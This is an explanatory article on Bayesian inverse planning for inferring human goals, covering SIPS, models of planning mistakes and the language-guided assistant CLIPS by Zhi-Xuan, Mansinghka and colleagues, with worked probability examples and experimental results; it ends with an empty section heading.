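# Vikash Mansinghka and Tan Zhi-Xuan on inferring human goals and assisting people

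## How machines inferred goals before 2020

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does or says. Vikash Mansinghka and Tan Zhi-Xuan, together with the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built programs that watch a person act, infer the goal and then help. Much of the difficulty comes from people's mistakes. If someone sets off in the wrong direction, a helper that assumes they meant to go that way will help with the wrong thing. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) note in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that 18-month-old children can already cope with such mistakes, and offer help to adults whose plans they have just seen fail.

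Mansinghka leads MIT's Probabilistic Computing Project, which, according to the university's profile page, *Vikash Mansinghka*, builds randomness and probability into the basic parts of software and hardware. Tenenbaum's side of the work is psychology. With students and colleagues he had spent years on statistical models of how people read each other's minds, an approach that Baker (2012), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, a thesis Tenenbaum supervised, set out at length. Zhi-Xuan was a doctoral student of both men, finished in 2025 with the thesis *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, and now runs a laboratory at the National University of Singapore. (Tan is the surname, but Zhi-Xuan publishes in a form that makes "Zhi-Xuan" the name to cite.)

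### Running a planner backwards

The idea common to all this work is inverse planning. A planner takes a goal and produces actions. An observer has the actions and wants the goal, so the observer asks of each candidate: if a planner had wanted this, how likely would it have been to act as it just did? Bayes' rule turns the answers into probabilities:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

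P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before anyone has moved. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, and the left-hand side is the posterior. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer divides each goal's product by the sum of the products for all goals, so that the posteriors add up to one.

Suppose an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, each equally likely at the start, and steps to the right. An agent seeking the yellow gem would take that step with probability 0.8, compared with 0.3 for the blue gem and 0.1 for the red gem.

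| Gem | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.67 |
| Blue | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.25 |
| Red | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.08 |

The posteriors then become the priors for the next step. If the agent now turns around, and that move has a likelihood of 0.1 under yellow, 0.6 under blue and 0.3 under red, the probability of yellow falls to 0.28, blue rises to 0.62 and red is 0.10.

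The arithmetic is trivial. The hard part is justifying likelihoods such as 0.8, which requires a theory of how people plan.

### Two puzzles

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their theory mainly on small puzzles, two of which recur throughout the research. In Doors, Keys and Gems, an agent walks through a maze to fetch one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. It can pick up keys on the way, but each key works only once. An agent that uses its only key on the wrong door may never be able to reach the gem. The maze has roughly 100,000 possible states, counting every combination of position, keys and doors.

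Block Words has a similar number of states but is more forgiving. The agent stacks lettered blocks into a tower that spells a word, and the observer has to guess which of five words it will be. When the words share letters, early moves fit several of them. The agent can always remove a misplaced block, so a mistake only delays it.

### Detours as noise

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) is the psychological starting point. Sixteen people watched short animations of a dot moving around a grid towards one of three marked goals. Each animation stopped partway, and they judged how likely each goal was. Some mazes had a solid wall in the middle, and others had a wall with a gap. When the dot walked round a wall that had a gap, people rated the goal just behind the wall as less likely, because an agent heading there would have gone through the gap. The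 paper's models closely reproduced such judgements. In these models, each step carries a penalty, and the agent usually, though not always, takes the step that leads to the goal with the lowest total penalty.

In the simplest of these models, the agent has one fixed goal, so the model can explain a detour only as erratic behavior. Baker and colleagues also tried a model in which the agent may change its mind and one in which it may have an errand to run on the way. The model with changing goals matched people best in this experiment. None of the models allows for a fourth explanation, that the agent wanted the same thing all along but had not thought the route through. This omission matters a great deal in Doors, Keys and Gems, though hardly at all in an open maze with no keys.

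Computer scientists had meanwhile arrived at nearly the same formula from another direction. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering the rewards an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that behaviour usually contains too little information to single out one answer, and proposed computing a probability for every possible reward function instead. This is BIRL, the method against which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues later measured their own. Its likelihood, written for a goal, is

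P(action | state, goal) = e^(α × Q(state, action)) / Z

Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes this action now and acts perfectly afterwards. Z is the sum of the same expression over all available actions, which makes the probabilities sum to one. α sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. With two actions worth 2 and 1, an agent with α = 1 picks the better one 73 per cent of the time, and an agent with α = 5 picks it more than 99 per cent of the time. Researchers call such an agent Boltzmann-rational, after the distribution in physics that has the same form.

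The problem is that Q assumes the agent will act "perfectly ever after," so a Boltzmann-rational agent must already have solved the maze to have these values. It knows the best route from every square but occasionally takes a wrong step.

People who fail to plan ahead behave differently. Suppose someone wants a gem behind two doors, picks up one key, walks eight squares to the first door, notices the second, and walks back for another key. An observer who treats each step away from the best route as a slip with probability 0.2 will give eight in a row a probability of about 0.0000026, and will by then be nearly certain that the person wants some other gem. Yet one common oversight explains all eight steps. Slips should also go in various directions, while this person walked briskly in one.

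Lowering α makes the detour less surprising by treating the agent as noisier. But as Baker and colleagues noted of their own noise setting, a model noisy enough to produce almost any path fits most paths moderately well and none closely, so the observer learns little from watching the agent.

An irreversible mistake is even worse. Once the agent has wasted its last key, every action is equally useless for reaching a gem behind a locked door, so all actions have the same Q-value for that goal. If no gem remains within reach, the posterior stops changing.

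### Counting the extra steps

Plan recognition, an older branch of AI, avoids some of this by scoring whole plans. Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner's 2009 version accepted a goal only if some optimal plan for it fitted the observed actions. That rule is too strict for agents that don't act optimally. On an 11-by-11 grid where the agent strayed from the shortest path, the rule eliminated all six candidate goals, including the one the agent reached.

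Their 2010 revision, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, ranks goals instead. For each one a standard planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. The smaller the first cost relative to the second, the better the goal predicts what the agent did. The 2020 comparison used a simpler adaptation, which scores a plan by its extra length over the best plan for the same goal:

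P(plan | goal) ∝ e^(−β × (length of plan − length of best plan))

Here β has the same role as α. The formula makes no assumption about when or why the extra steps occur, which looks like an improvement on assuming independent slips. It still handles the walker with one key badly. Eight squares out and eight back make 16 extra steps, which at β = 1 multiplies the score of the true gem by about one ten-millionth. The full penalty applies as soon as the walker reaches the wrong door, because any route to the true gem must then include the way back. Each square of the return adds two extra steps to the route to a gem near that door, so the two gems score equally only when the walker is back where the detour began. A human observer would have changed their mind when the walker turned around. After an irreversible mistake, no plan can reach the true goal, so the method rules that goal out.

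### The price of solving everything first

These methods are also slow. BIRL needs Q for every goal, and computing Q means solving the whole task. Ramachandran and Amir called this "an expensive operation" and reduced the work with a sampler that moves between neighbouring reward functions and repairs the previous solution instead of starting again. Their comparison with earlier work used random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. Doors, Keys and Gems has about 100,000 states, and each extra door can double that number.

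Plan recognition needs plans only from the agent's current state, which takes far less computation than solving for every state, but it needs them for every possible goal. In Ramírez and Geffner's harder version of Block Words, with six blocks and 20 possible words, each problem took 40 runs of the planner. With a planner that guarantees the shortest plan, these runs took between 20 and 35 minutes on average. With a greedy planner they took under a minute, but the right word was among the top candidates in only 73 per cent of cases, even when every action had been observed. A helper that follows someone step by step would have to repeat these runs after each move.

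### Why a machine would want the posterior

To help someone, a machine must act on its guess about their goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) modeled this as a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. The human knows the reward function and the robot does not, but the robot's payoff is the human's reward. The paper proposed this as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to act on what people value. Under this definition, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee rather than try to get coffee for itself.

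An assistance game also changes how a sensible person behaves. In one of their examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot with no initial view of their preferences would conclude from this that they prefer staples, perhaps strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot understands that as a sign of near indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains about 4 on the robot's. Standard inverse planning assumes that people act as though nobody were watching, which is often a poor strategy in an assistance game.

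Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the best pair of strategies can depend only on the current state and the robot's posterior over rewards. An assisting machine therefore has to remember only this posterior from earlier in the game, and a goal-inference program can supply it by updating it quickly and accurately. Solving the game remained difficult. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave a method for larger games and tested it on a robot helping to cook one of several recipes, but still described value alignment in the real world as far off.

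### Planners inside probabilistic programs

Mansinghka's group proposed deriving likelihoods from probabilistic programs instead. A probabilistic program is ordinary code that also makes random choices. For example, it might pick a gem at random, run a planner to find a route to it, and output the steps. Inference works backwards from observed steps to the gems that probably led to them. This approach doesn't need a separate formula for human error, because the planner's mistakes represent the person's.

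Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues, including Mansinghka as senior author but not Zhi-Xuan, tried this with a path planner from robotics in *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents* (2017). They objected to the earlier methods because those work out an action for every possible state. Their planner grows a tree of random paths until one has a clear line to the goal, then shortens that path. Two settings control the number of restarts and refinements, and higher values bring the path closer to the shortest one.

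In one test, a simulated drone flew past an opening at the bottom of an enclosure, and the program inferred that the drone's goal was outside. When that opening was closed, the program estimated a fair chance that the same flight was headed for a goal inside. Another test used video of two real people walking among tables. As more of the walk was shown, the estimated probability that they were heading for the same spot rose from 0.63 to 0.82, roughly matching the judgments of 30 people.

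But such a planner makes thousands of hidden random choices, and the exact probability of a given path is a sum over all of them that is too large to compute. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues instead simulated new paths for each proposed goal so that the unknown probabilities cancel, or estimated those probabilities with the help of a neural network. They called the examples "quite preliminary". More importantly for later work, their agent plans its entire route before it moves, so it can choose a clumsy path but cannot set off with half a plan and find a locked door in the way.

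Cusumano-Towner, Saad and colleagues (2018) introduced Gen, a system for writing probabilistic programs that lets the programmer tailor the inference method to the problem. Zhi-Xuan later joined the team that maintains Gen.

The Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, is a symbolic language for describing tasks. A state is a list of facts, such as which keys the agent holds and which doors are locked, and each action has preconditions and effects. For example, to unlock a door, the agent must stand beside it with a key; afterwards the door is open and the key is gone. Any planner that reads PDDL can work on a maze, a blocks puzzle or a new task without changes to its code.

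A particle filter, also known as sequential Monte Carlo, updates the inference as observations arrive. It starts with a set of guesses, called particles, such as ten for each gem. After each observation, the filter extends every particle by one step and multiplies its weight by the probability of that observation under the particle's guess. Once a few particles hold most of the weight, the filter copies them and drops those with little weight. The total weight of the particles for a gem approximates that gem's posterior probability. The filter may drop a goal that later turns out to be right, especially during a long detour. In SIPS, the 2020 algorithm, each particle holds a partial plan as well as a goal.

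## 2020–2021: Inferring goals from mistaken and failed plans

Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) treats the person it observes as a boundedly rational planner, who tries to plan efficiently but can search only a limited way ahead. In the model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built, the simulated agent makes mistakes only while planning, then follows the resulting plan exactly. A Boltzmann-rational agent, by contrast, knows which actions are best but doesn't always take them.

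### A planner that stops early

The program produces behaviour like this:

1. Draw a goal from the prior, such as one of three gems.
2. Draw a search budget, the number of states the agent will examine before it stops thinking.
3. Search for a route with a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm.
4. Follow the resulting plan, even if it ends short of the goal.
5. When the plan runs out, or the agent lands in a state the plan did not cover, go back to step 2.

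The budget comes from a negative binomial distribution. After each state, the agent continues with probability q and otherwise counts one failure. It stops after r failures. The main tests used r = 2 and q = 0.95, for an average of rq/(1 − q) = 38 states. The most likely budgets are 18 and 19, and very short and very long searches are rare.

A* gives every state s that it could examine next a score, f(s, g) = c(s) + h(s, g). Here c is the cost of getting to s, and h is a heuristic, a quick estimate of the distance from s to the goal g. Ordinary A* always examines the state with the lowest score. The noisy version picks at random, with probability

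P(s) ∝ e^(−f(s, g)/γ)

If two states score 10 and 10.2 and γ is 0.1, their weights are in the ratio 1 to e^(−2), so the agent examines the better state, which scores 10, with probability 0.88 and the other with probability 0.12. Raising γ to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40. When the budget runs out, the agent sets off for the last state it examined.

The interesting mistakes come from the heuristic. In Doors, Keys and Gems, it measures the distance to the gem and ignores doors, so a square just behind a locked door can score very well. If the search stops before it has found the second door, the agent will use its only key on the first. This also explains why a person might walk eight squares to a door and then have to turn back for another key. All eight steps can follow from a single short-sighted plan, so the model needs only one oversight to explain them, instead of eight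 separate slips.

### Following the agent step by step

The exact posterior is a sum over every series of plans the agent might have made, and there are too many of these to compute it. SIPS approximates it with a particle filter in which each particle holds a goal and a partial plan. When a new observation arrives, most particles already have an action planned for that moment, so only those whose plans have run out call the planner again. Gordon (2020), in *Building machines that better understand human goals*, quotes Mansinghka on the underlying idea that to infer someone's goals, "you don't need to think further ahead than they do."

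SIPS then reweights the particles by how well their plans predicted the observation. Observed positions are slightly noisy, with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square, so if a particle is one square off, its weight falls by a factor of about 3,000 relative to one in the right place.

If the filter has dropped the true goal during a long detour, SIPS can bring it back with a step called rejuvenation, which proposes changes to individual particles. One kind of change gives the particle a new goal, preferably one near the agent's current position, and simulates new plans for it. The other keeps the goal but replans from around the moment when the particle's prediction diverged from the agent's path. SIPS accepts or rejects each proposal by a standard rule (Metropolis–Hastings) that favours better explanations of what the agent did and corrects for how the proposal was generated.

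### The wasted key

In the paper's best example, an agent wants a blue gem that lies behind more than one door. It picks up a key, and at this point any of the three gems could plausibly be its goal. When it walks past the door to the red gem, red becomes unlikely. At step 19 it ignores two more keys at the bottom of the maze and turns towards the first of the blue gem's doors, which makes blue the most likely goal. Two steps later it unlocks that door with its only key and can no longer reach the gem, but SIPS still infers that blue is the goal.

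BIRL ended with red as the most probable goal. Plan recognition finally divided its probability equally among all three gems, even though it had already ruled out red. SIPS can handle this case because the likelihood it gives a goal depends only on how probable the agent's moves were for a short-sighted planner with that goal, not on whether the goal can still be reached.

People seem to interpret such scenes much as SIPS does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed ten trajectories, six of them with detours or failures, to eight people, who judged the likely goal every six steps. (The supplement gives the number as five.) Average human judgments correlated 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with BIRL. With so few people, all from MIT, this is a pilot result.

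### Accuracy and speed

The larger comparison covered four domains: Doors, Keys and Gems; Block Words; Taxi; and Intrusion Detection. Taxi is a small grid with 125 states and three goals. Intrusion Detection, in which an agent attacks computer servers, has 20 goals and about 10^30 states.

Ordinary BIRL sampled up to 250,000 states from the whole task, while "oracle" BIRL sampled only states that occur in the test trajectories, which no real observer could know in advance. In the table, accuracy is the share of trajectories for which a method ranked the true goal first, measured a quarter and three quarters of the way through.

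| Domain | Method | Accuracy at 1/4 | Accuracy at 3/4 | Seconds per step | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | SIPS | 0.53 | 0.67 | 2.55 | 1,429 |
| | BIRL | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 10,000 |
| | Oracle BIRL | 0.42 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 2,500 |
| Doors, Keys and Gems | SIPS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 2,099 |
| | BIRL | 0.33 | 0.33 | 154 | 250,000 |
| | Oracle BIRL | 0.44 | 0.80 | 7.01 | 10,000 |
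| Block Words | SIPS | 0.78 | 0.91 | 4.15 | 2,506 |
| | BIRL | 0.42 | 0.56 | 63.6 | 250,000 |
| | Oracle BIRL | 0.73 | 0.96 | 2.12 | 10,000 |
| Intrusion Detection | SIPS | 0.65 | 0.87 | 28.0 | 13,321 |
| | BIRL | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,069 | 250,000 |
| | Oracle BIRL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 6.00 | 10,000 |

SIPS clearly beat ordinary BIRL outside Taxi, but mostly because BIRL had not finished solving the task. BIRL's scores of 0.33 with three goals and 0.05 with 20 are no better than random guessing. In Taxi, which is small enough to solve, BIRL overtook SIPS by a wide margin. Oracle BIRL was ahead of SIPS in all four domains by the three-quarter mark. At the quarter mark, when knowing the goal would be more useful to a helper, SIPS led in every domain except Intrusion Detection, where it was far behind oracle BIRL. At the three-quarter mark in the three larger domains, SIPS ranked the true goal first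 less often than oracle BIRL but gave it more probability.

That confidence was sometimes misplaced. On the non-optimal Intrusion Detection trajectories, the probability that SIPS gave to the true goal three-quarters of the way through averaged 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Probabilities with that average can vary that much only if practically all of them are 0 or 1. So in about one case in five, SIPS gave almost all the probability to wrong goals, presumably because the filter had dropped the right one.

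Rejuvenation might have helped in some of these cases, but the main accuracy tests did not use it because it is hard to tune and slows the program down, and SIPS did well enough without it on most trajectories. According to the supplement, though, it is necessary for highly sub-optimal and failed plans. The speeds in the table come from a configuration with 10 particles per goal and no rejuvenation, whereas the success with the wasted key came from one with 30 particles per goal and rejuvenation.

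Plan recognition, which appears only in the supplement, was often the most accurate method. On non-optimal Block Words trajectories, it ranked the right word first every time, even a quarter of the way through, when SIPS did so 80 per cent of the time. But it needed up to 30 times as much computation per step. On non-optimal Intrusion Detection trajectories, it averaged 330 seconds per step, compared with 27 for SIPS. These results favour plan recognition when the observer has plenty of time and the agent can undo its mistakes.

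Timing comparisons with BIRL are less reliable because SIPS ran in the programming language Julia on one computer, and BIRL ran in Python on a faster one. The number of states visited doesn't depend on language or machine. SIPS visited 19 to 119 times fewer states than ordinary BIRL in the three larger domains, though this partly reflects the limit of 250,000 that the experimenters chose. It visited at most about five times fewer states than oracle BIRL, and in Intrusion Detection it visited more.

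Published claims about the speed of SIPS differ. Gordon reported in 2020 that it was 20 to 150 times faster than BIRL, while Zhi-Xuan's 2024 *Research Statement* cited the same 2020 paper but put the gain at 100 to 1,000 times. Gordon's claim is the better summary of the 2020 experiments. It roughly fits the three larger domains, where SIPS was 15, 38 and 179 times faster by average time per step, though in Taxi SIPS was about 16 times slower. Only Doors, Keys and Gems supports a figure in Zhi-Xuan's range, with SIPS 179 times faster for the average step and about 1,000 times faster for the start-up computation alone. *Research Statement* also gives a time of 13.3 milliseconds per step, compared with 860 in the 2020 table, so the software had become much faster by then.

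### When the agent plans differently

SIPS's own model of an agent generated the non-optimal trajectories, with the same settings that SIPS then assumed. One reviewer of the submission called this evaluation circular, and two others asked how SIPS would do if the agent planned differently. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues responded by testing SIPS on agents that didn't match its assumptions and on real people.

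In Doors, Keys and Gems, accuracy at the three-quarter mark was 0.73 when the agents' settings matched those SIPS assumed. It fell to 0.53 for agents that gave up searching much sooner and to 0.58 for Boltzmann-rational agents. It rose to 0.90 for agents with a better heuristic than SIPS assumed, because the goals of good planners are easier to infer, even with a slightly wrong model.

Five people also made 30 plans each, 15 in each puzzle. SIPS scored 0.79 on their maze plans and 0.73 on their word-puzzle plans. A reviewer asked whether these people had backtracked and made mistakes or had planned well, and the published paper leaves this open. SIPS scored 0.80 on optimal agents in both puzzles, so the maze result in particular could come from people who made few mistakes.

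The choice of heuristic mattered most. SIPS inferred the goals of Block Words agents correctly 77 per cent of the time when it used the same heuristic as the agents. With a cruder heuristic, which only counts the parts of the goal still missing, accuracy fell to 33 per cent, where chance was 20 per cent. The conference accepted Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' paper on the understanding that they would acknowledge such mismatches as a limitation. They concede in the results that the model "cannot possibly capture all aspects of human planning", but their limitations section covers other matters, such as finite lists of goals and environments without chance events.

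### Misspelled words and false steps

The 2020 model doesn't account for someone who plans well and then drops a block, or who stacks "paer" while meaning to spell "pear". *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), by Alanqary, Lin and colleagues including Zhi-Xuan, Mansinghka and Tenenbaum, added both kinds of mistake. In the extended model, the agent may at any step swap its goal for a scrambled version of the same word, and may later swap it back. It also occasionally takes an unplanned action, with probability 0.05 in the best-fitting version.

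The team recruited larger groups of people online and designed 16 trajectories for each puzzle, some optimal and others with particular mistakes. In Doors, Keys and Gems, the judgments of 18 people correlated at 0.87 with those of the full model. When an agent wasted a key on the way to the red gem, people recognised its goal as soon as the door opened, though they could see that it would never reach the gem. The Boltzmann model's inferences shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one still within reach. That model fitted people's judgments best at α = 0.125, the noisiest setting the team tried. At that setting, an agent choosing between actions worth 2 and 1 picks the better one only 53 per cent of the time.

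In Block Words, the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with those of 27 people. People who saw "paer" understood that the agent meant "pear". The Boltzmann model gave "reap" a higher probability, because "paer" is fewer moves from "reap" than from "pear".

Alanqary and colleagues fitted each model's settings to the same judgments they used to score it, but the full model also led under most other settings. Simpler models did slightly better than the full model on trajectories with only slips of action. In Block Words, the Boltzmann model did well even on planning mistakes, probably because they took only one or two moves to undo and so looked like slips. Modeling planning helps when an oversight takes long to undo or is irreversible, but it needs to be combined with a model of slips.

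The participants were better at inferring the agent's goal despite its mistakes than at noticing the mistakes. When asked afterwards whether the agent had made a mistake, they spotted it 81 per cent of the time in the maze and 70 per cent in Block Words, but they correctly identified slips of action only 20 per cent of the time.

### Failing at a goal and not wanting it

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues connect this work to value alignment, arguing that machines acting on people's behalf must not take a failure to achieve a goal as evidence that the person never wanted it. Zhi-Xuan's example, in Gordon, was social media, where algorithms draw on "reflexive and unplanned usage" and lead people into dependency. Mansinghka described the work as part of a "larger moonshot" to reverse-engineer the common sense of an 18-month-old. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the 2016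 paper on assistance games, called the work a step towards modelling, and so inverting, "the actual process by which humans generate behavior from goals and preferences."

Taken literally, the claim about failure is too strong. By Bayes' rule, a failure counts against a goal if someone with that goal would have been unlikely to fail in that way. SIPS estimates how likely the failure was. A short-sighted person who wants the blue gem might well waste a key on its first door, but a person who wants the red one probably wouldn't, so this failure is evidence for blue.

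But the estimate depends on the assumed planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can never justify that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and many pairs of R and p produce exactly the same behaviour. The person with the wasted key may have wanted the gem and planned badly, wanted to do exactly what they did and planned perfectly, or even wanted the reverse and been perfectly bad at getting it. All of these accounts can predict every move in every maze, so watching the person for longer does not show which is right.

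A preference for simple explanations doesn't help either. Reversing the sign of both the rewards and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The account in which people want to do exactly what they do is among the shortest, while a believable account has to describe many human biases. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the claims about short descriptions for any reasonable programming language, and argue less formally that the believable account is longer. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which no observation can provide.

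SIPS has such assumptions built in. Its list of goals includes collecting each of three gems but not wasting keys, and its planner always looks for a way to reach the goal. These assumptions make the posterior well defined, and the tests with mismatched agents show that the assumed planner can be somewhat wrong without much harm. The tests do not show how to find a roughly right planner, and the Block Words result with the wrong heuristic suggests that having one matters. The experimenters could also measure accuracy only because they knew the agents' goals, and nobody has a similar set of correct answers for a person's values.

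The human data are a better reply. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share some normative assumptions. A model that closely matches human observers' judgments has captured some of those assumptions, at least for mazes and misspelled words. It is unclear how far this extends, because people's judgments of what is rational also vary between cultures and even within one person.

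In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah welcomed the model of mistakes as a move in the right direction but raised a related doubt, noting that the tests had at most 20 goals. Once a model allows for blunders, each goal can explain more behaviour, and if the list of goals is long, several may explain the same blunder equally well. Zhi-Xuan and others later extended SIPS to hundreds of goals, which deals more directly with the amount of computation needed than with this ambiguity.

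### Unwanted help and surveillance

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warned that a machine that steps in whenever someone's plan looks poor may reduce that person's autonomy, and they asked for safeguards to ensure that the people it helps consent willingly. They worried more about surveillance and manipulation. Their program was nowhere near ready for such uses in 2020, but they thought it highly likely that governments, militaries and the security industry would adopt mature versions of similar technology. In particular, they mentioned the search for "suspicious intent", which could harm groups that the police already watch too closely.

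The Intrusion Detection domain is a small-scale example of the danger. SIPS divides all its probability among the goals on its list, and all 20 goals in that domain are attacks. It would therefore assign all its probability to attacks even if an administrator were doing harmless maintenance on the servers.

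## 2023–2024: Using instructions as well as actions to help a person

SIPS inferred goals only from actions, so it often needed several moves before one goal stood out. People who want help usually say something too. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Mansinghka and Tenenbaum, combined both kinds of evidence in a two-player version of Doors, Keys and Gems. A person wants one of four gems, and a robot can fetch keys and unlock doors but cannot pick up gems. Each key fits only doors of its own colour. The program observes the game, using one instruction from the person to the robot and both players' moves to infer which gem the team is after.

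In one maze, the person can walk straight to the green gem, while the other three gems and the robot are behind a red door and a blue door. The person asks the robot to unlock the blue door. Getting the green gem doesn't require opening a door, and the red gem is closer to the red door, so yellow and blue are the likely goals before anyone has moved. Over 20 such scenarios, the program gave the true goal an average probability of 0.64 at the start, compared with 0.25 when it had no instruction. In two groups of 60 people, those given the instructions averaged 0.51 and those without them averaged 0.23. By the end of the scenarios the difference had almost disappeared, because the moves alone revealed the goal. The program's inferences correlated with people's at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without.

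A full model of such a team would have to include the robot's beliefs about the person's goal, the person's beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. Ying and colleagues avoided this nesting by treating the person and robot as a single agent with one goal and one plan. They admitted that this is odd, since people who already share a plan have no reason to announce it, but defended it as an approximation that takes little computation.

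### From a plan to a sentence

CLIPS puts the program in the robot's place, where it has to help as well as infer. The same four researchers introduced it in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024). It models the person as follows:

1. The person has a goal from a fixed list, with all goals equally likely at first.
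2. The person works out a joint plan, which covers both their own actions and the robot's.
3. At each turn the person carries out their part, choosing cheaper actions with higher probability.
4. Now and then the person speaks. They pick a few important actions from the next part of the plan, such as handing over a key, and mention up to three of them (four in household tasks).
5. A language model turns this command into English.

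To infer the goal, the program runs the model backwards. It never asks the language model what the person wants. It asks only how probable the person's exact words would be as a translation of each possible command, and then adds up the results:

P(words | plan) = Σ P(words | command) × P(command | plan)

Suppose the person says "Can you pass me the red key?" To get the yellow gem, they need a red key from the robot, and to get the blue gem, they need a red key and a blue key. Suppose also that the language model gives this sentence a probability of 0.02 if the command is to hand over a red key, and almost zero for any other command. If the goal is the yellow gem, the sentence has a likelihood of 0.02. If the goal is the blue gem, the person could have mentioned the red key, the blue key or both, so if these are equally likely, the likelihood is about 0.007. The sentence is therefore about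 three times as likely if the goal is the yellow gem. If the person then heads for the blue gem, the program can still conclude that they asked for only part of what they need, and fetch both keys.

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues used language models that were already old in 2024, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters for the maze and davinci-002 for household tasks. They chose these because models trained further on instructions or human preferences tend to give overconfident probabilities.

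Planning for two players takes a lot of computation, and the program has to do it for every goal. In the maze it uses real-time heuristic search, which looks ahead from the current position, stores better estimates of how many moves remain, and reuses them on later turns. Suppose a search stops 12 moves ahead, at a state estimated to be 8 moves from the goal. The whole route is then estimated at 20 moves, so a state 5 moves along it gets a new estimate of 15, even if the original heuristic had put it at 9.

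Each of these searches can examine up to 262,144 states, whereas the simulated agents in the main SIPS tests examined 38 on average. CLIPS therefore drops the 2020 theory of mistakes. It models a person who plans well and occasionally slips, much like the Boltzmann-rational agent in BIRL. It considers 33 levels of reliability and, in the maze, four ways of weighing the person's effort against the robot's, since some people would rather ask for a key than fetch it. But none of these settings can explain a long detour as the result of a single oversight. In the only maze problem where CLIPS got the goal badly wrong, the person had acted inefficiently.

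### Why the robot must ignore its own behaviour

A bystander can infer the person's goal from both players' moves, but a robot that treated its own moves as evidence would mislead itself. Suppose the person wants either a gem behind a locked door, for which the joint plan has the robot fetch a key at once, or a gem within easy reach, for which the robot has nothing to do. The robot is unsure which and waits for three turns. If waiting has a probability of 0.2 per turn under the first goal and 0.9 under the second, three turns of waiting favour the second by 0.729 to 0.008, or about 91 to 1. The robot would infer from its own waiting that the person needs no help, and would keep waiting.

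CLIPS prevents this with the do-operator, from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Writing do(action) means that something outside the model set the action, so the action is not evidence about its usual causes. The robot's moves come from its own decisions, not from the person's plan, so the program multiplies each goal's weight only by the probabilities of what the person did and said. It still accounts for what the robot's moves changed, such as which doors are now open.

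### Acting before the goal is certain

The robot chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the average cost of reaching the possible goals after that action, weighted by each goal's probability. Suppose the person wants one of two gems, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the robot opens door A, reaching the first gem costs 6 and reaching the second costs 14, so the expected cost is 9.2. If it opens door B, reaching either gem costs 7, so the robot opens door B.

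Door A: 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 14 = 9.2

Door B: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 = 7

The robot opens door B, though door A is better for the more likely goal. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues compared the expected-cost rule with one that draws a goal at random from the posterior and plans for it. In a similar maze, the random rule opened the riskier door 66 per cent of the time, and over all the maze problems its plans were 9 per cent longer. The random rule did better in the problem where CLIPS had inferred the wrong goal, because it sometimes gave the right help by luck, while the expected-cost rule always gave the wrong help.

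A robot following the expected-cost rule never acts just to gain information. The rule scores every action as if the robot will know the goal from the next step onwards, whatever it does now, so the value of an answer doesn't count towards a question's score. In the example, a robot that knew the goal would open door A for the first gem and door B for the second, at an expected cost of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 7 = 6.4. Opening door B straight away has an expected cost 0.6 higher, so any question that costs less than 0.6 is worth asking. But the rule would give a question costing 0.2 the same score as a pointless pause costing 0.2.

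CLIPS cannot ask clarifying questions, because only the person can speak. The 2024 paper leaves such questions to future work, which would need a planner that looks ahead to what the robot might learn. In a research statement from the same year, Zhi-Xuan wrote that uncertainty about the goal allows a CLIPS assistant "to ask clarifying questions", but the published system does not have this ability.

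### Mazes and dinner tables

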